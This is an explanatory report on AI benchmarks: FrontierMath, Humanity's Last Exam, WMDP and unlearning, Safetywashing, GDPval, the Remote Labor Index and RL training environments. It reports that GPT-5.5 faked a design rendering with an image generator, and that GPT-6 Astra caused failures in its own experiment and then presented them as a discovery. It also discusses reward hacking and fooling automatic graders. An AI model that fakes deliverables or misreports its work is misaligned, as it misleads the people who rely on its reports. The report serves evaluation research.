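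OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's FrontierMath score in its second paragraph and calls the tier saturated. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved all but one. The announcement also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." As with o3, Epoch's work gave OpenAI a headline, but this time readers could look up who had paid for the benchmark and what OpenAI could see.

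The scores give little support to the idea that exclusive access put OpenAI far ahead, since rivals without that access did nearly as well or better. In the same announcement, Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 83%. That is a difference of two problems in favour of Anthropic, which had never seen any of the problems. Google held the record twice.

It is much harder to say whether FrontierMath sped up the whole field. Companies that never saw the problems still knew their scores and could train on research mathematics to raise them. OpenAI might also have used the benchmark to find better methods that other companies then rediscovered or copied. But all three companies had other reasons to work on mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers. They would surely have made a lot of progress without Epoch.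 To estimate the benchmark's contribution, someone would need to know how well these models would have done without it. Failing that, it would help to know how often OpenAI's researchers ran it and what they changed as a result, which OpenAI could publish.

### Open problems and open terms

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry money and access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states OpenAI's role on the benchmark's pages and often gives the numbers of visible and hidden problems when it announces an OpenAI score. It has also disclosed smaller payments. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the result whatever it was.

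Epoch has also changed who owns the problems. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduces a benchmark of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and credits a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences in its first line. One problem asks for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Nobody has found one, but a computer could quickly check a proposed answer. Epoch publishes the questions and sells access to the checking programs to anyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. Buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed a problem if their AI solves it.

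This removes the secrecy and the special treatment, but not the worry about acceleration. Epoch now openly sells an automatic checker for research problems, which is useful for improving AI systems. When the full benchmark launched in July 2026, OpenAI was still the only organisation that had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

The newest version has no private part. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose these as both significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. Epoch has published the problems and all the code, so every company has the same access.

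GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which Epoch doesn't count towards the score, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. Contamination will become a problem once people publish solutions, so Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends. Until then, there are no answers for a developer to see early or a model to memorise, so a company can raise its score only by building a system that is better at research mathematics.

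## Capability tests built by the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety works to reduce the risks of advanced AI and also makes some of the best-known tests of what AI can do. In 2024 it released WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and in 2025 Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Between the two releases, its researchers warned in a paper that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. The paper's method can also be applied to the Center's own tests.

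### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, got the idea for a replacement from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy. In the paper *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's progress, risks and governance. The Center built the exam with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers.

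Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. Every question has a short official answer, so a language model can grade responses by comparing them with it. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

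They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, or $200 per public question. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the final set.

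This filter guaranteed low scores at first. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and a model always answers 600 correctly, answers another 100 correctly half the time, and always misses the other 300. It would score 65%. The filter removes the 650 questions the model happens to answer correctly, and the model would score about 7% on the remaining 350. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little.

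The table comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. The organisers also prompted each model to give its confidence in each answer. Calibration error is the typical gap between that confidence and how often the model was right, so lower is better.

| Model | Released before or after the exam | Accuracy | Calibration error |
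|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Before | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | After | 7.8% | 75% |
| o1 | Before | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | Before | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | After | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | After | 25.3% | 50% |

Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. They were slightly early, as the record on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The testing company Artificial Analysis has since recorded 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company now lists the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations" and uses a variant, HLE-Diamond, in its main index.

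The highest score a model could fairly earn is probably well below 100%. The organisers had students from leading American universities work through a sample of 200 questions, and found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers, rising to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The research organisation FutureHouse had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The organisers replied that a single dissenting reviewer often misses evidence for the official answer, such as a decades-old paper.

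FutureHouse could check the answers because the organisers had published them, unlike most of FrontierMath's. But publishing them also lets any developer train on the exam, so the *Nature* paper lists later models separately. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect such training, and added a second set from late submissions.

### Who uses the exam, and what Scale AI gains

Companies soon began quoting the exam when they released models. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores that xAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Moonshot and OpenAI reported for their own models. Its entry for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, 44.4%, is dated the day that model launched in July 2025. Zoom complains in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that people mix up scores on the full exam and the text-only part, and that most leaderboards leave out models that use tools. A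 company can therefore often choose a flattering comparison.

Researchers also use the exam to show that their methods make AI more capable. *ReThinker* (2026) uses it to test a method for scientific reasoning, and *SCOPE* (2025) uses it to test a way of making AI agents more effective.

Scale AI helped fund the exam, ran the collection website with the Center and hosts a leaderboard on its own site. This gives it publicity and a reputation as a judge of AI models. Because Scale AI sells training data, it could also gain in other ways. The record of 70,000 attempts could show it where leading models were weak, and the project put it in touch with many experts who can write hard questions. Most of the 13,000 questions that the models failed never entered the public exam, but they would be useful practice material. Once companies compete on a score, they also have a reason to buy similar questions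 written by experts.

None of this shows that Scale AI used the project to sell data. Its role was far more open than OpenAI's in FrontierMath, since the first page of the paper names it. But the *Nature* paper declares no competing interests, and it should have told readers that Scale AI, where many of its authors worked, sells data to the developers whose models they ranked.

### WMDP and the removal of dangerous knowledge

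The Center built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) with Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants, at a cost of over $200,000. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. AI companies and governments already had tests of hazardous knowledge, but these were private, and each covered only a few ways of causing harm. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted a public test that outside researchers could use to work on removing such knowledge from models (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024).

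A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself be dangerous, so WMDP instead tests knowledge that is a prerequisite for the dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or a single component of it. A quiz on the parts of a lock would work the same way, because someone who can't name the parts probably can't pick the lock, and the quiz doesn't teach anyone how to.

Li and colleagues removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the whole set against American export controls. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions to test whether the public questions were a good substitute for the sensitive ones. Two open models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team tried to remove the knowledge from the models. This result is encouraging,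 but it covers only two models and one subject.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to be much help to an attacker, but a model with a high score might still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan.

Unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who can trick the model into answering. Li and colleagues' unlearning method, CUT, trains the model further on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal activity towards that of a model told to act as a novice. On ordinary text, it penalises any change from the original model. CUT lowered one 34-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's MMLU score fell less, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

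CUT was still too imprecise, because it also removed much of what a smaller model knew about introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. It did not stop people who had their own copy of a model from teaching it the hazardous knowledge again.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses WMDP to test a newer unlearning method. The benchmark is also part of a British government collection of AI tests, as Inspect Evals' *WMDP* shows. Researchers do well on WMDP by lowering a model's score without making it worse at other tasks, so competition on the benchmark encourages them to make models less dangerous.

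### The "Safetywashing" test

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks measure something that wouldn't improve anyway as models become more capable. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They rescaled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results.

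Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models. (This version of the formula assumes no ties.) The result is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer result.

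| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
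| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study how people could supervise an AI system with more knowledge than they have. The TruthfulQA result supports Duan's concern that a truthfulness benchmark might give models higher scores for having more knowledge.

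The choice of metric can matter as much as what is being measured. When the researchers measured calibration on MMLU with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. When they used the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam also uses, the correlation was 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues advised benchmark makers to report these correlations and to design tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability. They advised safety researchers to work on problems that will remain, or get worse, as developers use more computing power. If larger models avoid misconceptions anyway, researchers might do more good by working on sycophancy, which got worse in more capable models. This is sensible advice about priorities, but a high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. The correlation also describes only the models tested, and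 a future model could be very knowledgeable and still deceive people.

### Applying the test to the Center's own exams

Humanity's Last Exam came out after *Safetywashing*, so Ren and colleagues didn't test it. The most similar benchmark they tested was GPQA, and the exam's correlation with capability is probably at least as high as GPQA's. The exam's accuracy score is an ordinary capability measure, which a developer can raise by building a more capable model.

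Calibration looks more promising, because Ren and colleagues found that it had little to do with accuracy on MMLU. On the exam, however, more accurate models also tend to be better calibrated. Ranking the eight models in the first table by accuracy and then by calibration gives almost the same order. Only four models change position, each by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/504, or about 0.95. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but higher accuracy can by itself reduce an overconfident model's calibration error. If a model's confidence is always 90% and it is right 3% of the time, its calibration error is 87 points. If its accuracy rises to 25%, the error falls to 65 points, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

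WMDP does much better. More capable models know more hazardous facts and so get worse results, so a developer can't improve on it simply by scaling up. But its results still correlate very closely with capability, at −87.5%. Anyone who ignores the benchmark's purpose could use it as a knowledge test, and a developer could do well on it by building a model that knows very little. Researchers therefore have to report MMLU or a similar test alongside it.

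One defence of the Center is that measuring an ability is different from improving it, so a developer that trains on Phan and colleagues' exam is responsible for what it builds. Phan and colleagues also never claimed that a high score on the exam made a model safe. Ren and colleagues meant their advice mainly for people trying to make models safer. Somebody also has to track the abilities that grow with scale, since some of them are dangerous.

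*Safetywashing* gives reasons to doubt that a benchmark can inform policy without also setting up what Ren and colleagues called an "implicit competition" between developers. They also found that developers often ignore instructions about how to use a benchmark. Google DeepMind, for example, had reported one test as a safety measure although the test's makers had included it only for comparison. If benchmark makers' intentions have so little effect, the Center can't rely on its own to prevent Humanity's Last Exam from becoming a training target.

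The exam probably hasn't sped up AI very much, because few customers will pay for knowledge of hummingbird tendons and companies were already training models on mathematics and science. Its benefit to policymakers is also modest. Phan and colleagues warned that even a high score would not show that a model could do research on its own, and policymakers can infer little from a score of 61% about what harm a model could do. WMDP is more likely to be worth the risk, because it lets researchers measure progress on a safeguard that companies have little commercial reason to develop.

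The exam's organisers wrote in their *Nature* paper that they want it to "hasten the transition" to tests of more open-ended abilities. The Center has since helped build one such test, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to train for that kind of work than for an academic exam.

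## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: measuring paid work

A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is little evidence that an AI system could do anyone's job. In autumn 2025 two groups published tests based on work that people do for pay. OpenAI's GDPval uses office tasks from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses mostly freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against human professionals on GDPval, but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of that difference comes from the kinds of work each group chose.

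### Why developers and critics wanted a test of paid work

Business leaders were trying to justify their spending on AI without good tools for measuring the returns, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in supplying such a tool. Its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says GDPval is meant to communicate progress on "how AI models can help people in the real world". GDPval's creators also wanted earlier evidence of economic effects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption and growth come too late to give much warning.

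Sceptics had a different reason for measuring paid work. AI kept beating people on new benchmarks, but its economic impact seemed to grow more slowly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, partly blame the benchmarks for this gap. Test makers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do instead of what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test.

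*Remote Labor Index* aims to give policymakers and the public common evidence about automation, and Scale AI's summary of the paper mentions automation's "onset and risks". For GDPval, OpenAI emphasises helping people, as one would expect from a company that sells the models, but both tests measure how often AI's work is as good as a professional's. Some critics think such tests push developers towards replacing workers, whatever their stated purpose.

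Whoever builds a test like this must decide which jobs to include, which parts of each job to turn into tasks, who will judge the results, and what standard the work must meet. For bookkeeping, the task could be to fill in a spreadsheet from a tidy folder of receipts or to find out why some receipts are missing. The judge could be another bookkeeper or the client. The AI system could pass by beating a human's work or just by producing something usable. Each choice could change the same AI system's score a great deal.

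OpenAI chose GDPval's jobs by starting from the largest parts of the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call that a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and includes chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. That selection makes sense for tracking the most expensive models, but OpenAI's is better for estimating how many workers AI might affect.

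### How GDPval works

OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, it looked for the mainly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. GPT-4o classified each occupation's official duties as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its duties, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

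People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished product. At least three reviewers checked every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. The median published task takes a professional five hours and is worth about $175 at typical wages.

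An expert in the same occupation scores a model on the published tasks by comparing its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

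Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and the older GPT-4o's was 12.5%. All of these models are now far behind the leaders, so current models would almost certainly score higher.

Appearance mattered a good deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time when the product was a PowerPoint presentation but only 14% when it was plain text. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting mistakes before handing them in, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care about appearance too, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the test, but a higher score may reflect neater slides rather than better judgement.

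Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also offers an automated grader. It agrees with human experts about whose work is better 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agree with each other, though that rate is itself low. The grader is based on GPT-5 and is less reliable when it grades work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models favour their own answers.

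### What a win rate means for a worker

Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate of 47.6% means that its work on these tasks was about as good as the experts', because a second expert exactly as good as the first would win half the comparisons if there were no ties. The rate does not mean that the model could do 47.6% of a job or replace 47.6% of workers, or that its work was useless in the comparisons it lost.

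An employer also needs to know how bad the losing work is. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated roughly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% bad or worse. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work would make up nearly 2% of everything it produced. These failures matter more to a company than dull slides do, because one wrong diagnosis could cost it more than the model had saved.

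Someone therefore has to check the work, which uses up most of the savings. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's usual time

The published tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times as fast as the expert. Its win rate was 39%, so if the expert reviews its work and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves the expert 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. With GPT-4o, the expert would have lost an hour. Because reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task, a model has to win more than 27% of the time to save any time.

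This calculation slightly underrates AI because it leaves out the time people spend checking each other's work, and because an expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 was useful mainly to people who could have done the task without it.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index starts from finished projects instead of occupations. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They added some commissioned work and projects found elsewhere online. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team published ten and keeps the rest private.

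Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product. Most also have a price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost $22,500. Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are estimates of the work's value. Together the projects are worth $143,991.

For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would. The AI succeeds if a majority finds that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and that such a client would accept it. Small flaws are allowed if the professional's work had similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

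Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because evaluators rejected nearly all the work. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects. But with a sample that small, evaluators could still have wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of the work, more than twice the best score at the time.

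The table combines those first results with the latest ones, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, gives a slightly higher figure of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5.

| System | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
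| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus, an AI agent | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

An automation rate counts a cheap logo and an expensive building design equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects were worth only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total price. The team therefore also reports the money an agent would have earned. Another measure, "autoflation", is how much cheaper the whole set of projects would become if clients used AI whenever it did acceptable work for less.

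Some of the rise to 15.8% comes from better test conditions. In 2025 some agents had a default limit of one hour per project. By July 2026 the Center was giving agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. These are reasonable conditions for finding out what AI can do, but nobody has published results for the 2025 models under them, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

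### Why the two tests disagreed

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own jobs | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Median time for a human | 5 hours (published tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical product | One document, spreadsheet or presentation | Design work, often in several files, including video and 3D models |
| The AI succeeds if | An expert rates its work at least as good as the human's | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the human's |
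| GPT-5's result | 39% | 1.7% |

The gap must come mainly from differences in the work being tested, since a stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index is unlikely to explain it. On GDPval, a good report loses if the human's is slightly better. A Remote Labor Index evaluator might well pass the same report, because a client would accept it.

One of the published projects is an interior design job. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants three designs for a bathroom, six furniture layouts for the apartment, and detailed plans for the best layout. The client asks for about eleven kinds of deliverable, including realistic pictures, a textured 3D model, a lighting plan and a plan for installing the toilet. If an agent got each kind right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eleven right 31% of the time, or only 2% of the time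 if it got each kind right 70% of the time.

A GDPval task from the property business would more likely be one piece of such a job. In an invented example, an expert might provide the measurements and ask for a two-page memo on which layout would suit a tenant who uses a wheelchair. A language model can do that by reading and writing, without having to open a design program or draw a bathroom consistently from three angles.

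The Center described what went wrong when three models attempted the design job. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. The 3D model was misshapen and had no textures, so nobody could have built from it. Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan of the three, but a client still wouldn't have accepted its work.

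An AI judge can miss a fake like GPT-5.5's, because finding it requires opening the project in the right software and inspecting the model it contains. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent. The agent ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate the human evaluators found.

On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success did not fall as projects got longer, so METR's method of estimating time horizons didn't fit the results. Agents could finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing a piece of music. The software and senses that a project required seem to have mattered more than its length. That obstacle is getting smaller. OpenAI reports that GPT-6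 Astra, released after the July results, scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for the previous model, and needed about half the time.

The Remote Labor Index also leaves out some work because AI was already good at it. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because they thought many such projects would provide little information. They also excluded back-end programming, which is hard to inspect in a web browser. If a fifth of all freelance projects were writing jobs, and AI could complete 80% of those and 2.5% of everything else, the overall automation rate would be 18%. Excluding work AI can already do is sensible for a benchmark that has to track progress for several years, but it means the reported 2.5% doesn't estimate the rate for freelance work as a whole. The paper needed to say this when it stated that most valuable remote work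 was "far beyond" AI's capabilities.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, has tried a more direct approach. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed periodically testing AI on tasks that people do regularly at work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI agents failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an expanded October edition in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

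Staff grade the work against the requirements they would use for a human colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. None of the six models in that edition, including the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks, met the standard for an employee.

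These percentages are not automation rates, because a model that meets 65% of the requirements on every task has not finished any of them and would score zero under the Remote Labor Index's rule. The requirements it misses may also be the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Most of the work may have been fine, but the conclusion would have misled anyone who trusted it.

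Epoch's results support the Remote Labor Index in showing that AI can do large parts of a job well and still not produce something an employer would accept without changes. They also lend some support to GDPval's more favourable picture, since a draft that meets 65% of the requirements can still help a colleague who checks it and fixes the mistakes. But the test is small and covers one research organisation, whose staff judge AI's attempts at their own jobs. Epoch has also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it lowers the average, just as the lack of writing projects does in the Remote Labor Index. The chart-making task is also the clearest case of automation in any of the three tests, because Epoch now uses AI for part of that work.

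Epoch AI gives the Center's Remote Labor Index a rating of "Not enough info". Outsiders can't check much of the benchmark because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

### The parts of a job that the tests leave out

People often have to work out what a client or manager wants before they can start. GDPval's requests contain the necessary background, and experts judged 89% of the published ones about as clear as real-life requests. But when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Agents on the Remote Labor Index couldn't have cleared up a vague brief, because their instructions told them not to ask questions. Epoch's tasks are better in this respect, since models have to gather some of the context themselves.

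GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork, tutoring and customer service. TheAgentCompany, a smaller test with simulated colleagues, covers some of what they miss, but its tasks are simpler. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also exclude physical work, which rules out many occupations entirely and parts of many others. Mollick observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues acknowledge some of this in the 2026 version of *GDPval* by calling their tasks "knowledge-work tasks", where the original summary had simply called them economically valuable.

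Responsibility for mistakes is harder to test. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index spent about 11 minutes on a project in 2025, and the benchmark excludes work whose quality only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's position in search results. An architect whose drawing is wrong may hear about it months later and have to correct it. The brief for the bathroom project makes the contractor responsible for checking every dimension on site, so even a design that passed the test would need a person to catch its errors before construction.

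## From measuring paid work to training AI to do it

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show AI developers which paid work their models still do badly. A growing industry sells developers simulated workplaces, with tasks that a computer can grade, for training models to do that work better. One of the best-known sellers is Mechanize, which three researchers from Epoch AI launched in 2025 with the aim of automating every job.

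### From one task to thousands

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler compares suppliers' invoices with the firm's orders, lists the overcharges and emails each supplier to ask for a refund. To test an AI on this work, a benchmark like GDPval would need a folder of invoices, instructions and an expert to judge the result.

To turn this into a training product, a supplier first builds a copy of the accounting program and an email system, both filled with invented records. Barber and Denain describe copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg financial terminal, and say that one copy might support hundreds of tasks. The supplier then writes the grader. A program can check the list of overcharges, and a language model can check the emails against a list of requirements. Finally, the supplier creates variants of the task. With 50 sets of invented suppliers, 20 kinds of billing mistake and five levels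 of difficulty, one task becomes 5,000. The data company iMerit advertises "controlled task variants" in *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, and offers the same product for benchmarking and for training.

The model then practises on the variants through reinforcement learning, perhaps attempting each one 64 times. Once the model passes a variant about 70% of the time, the developer may drop that variant and move on to harder ones.

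The automatic grader makes this practical. GDPval's experts need over an hour for each comparison, so judging 64 attempts at each of 1,000 variants would take them more than 30 years of full-time work. But models can fool automatic graders. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that human evaluators did, and training with such a judge would reward work that no client would accept. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as their main worry about quality.

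Mechanize tells job applicants that an engineer usually spends about a week on one task, mostly on making the grader reliable. The engineer also has to explain why leading models fail the task. A failure shows a real weakness if the model made an important design decision without consulting the people it should have asked, but the task is faulty if the grader required a particular name that the model couldn't have known. A good benchmark needs the same care, and Mechanize's customers use its tasks for measurement as well as training.

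### Who pays for the environments

Mathematics and programming came first, but Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing reports and updating customer records, had become a major area of growth. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of a product like the chat program Slack costs around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

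The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest figure reported. Fleet, a seller of environments that makes copies of workplace programs, has reached a valuation of $750 million, according to Palazzolo in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*.

Developers spend far more on computing than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At that rate, a developer that bought 1,000 tasks at $500 each would spend $500,000 on the tasks and $2.4 million on computing, so it could save money by paying more for better tasks. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells expensive tasks, but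 the arithmetic is sound if the estimate is right.

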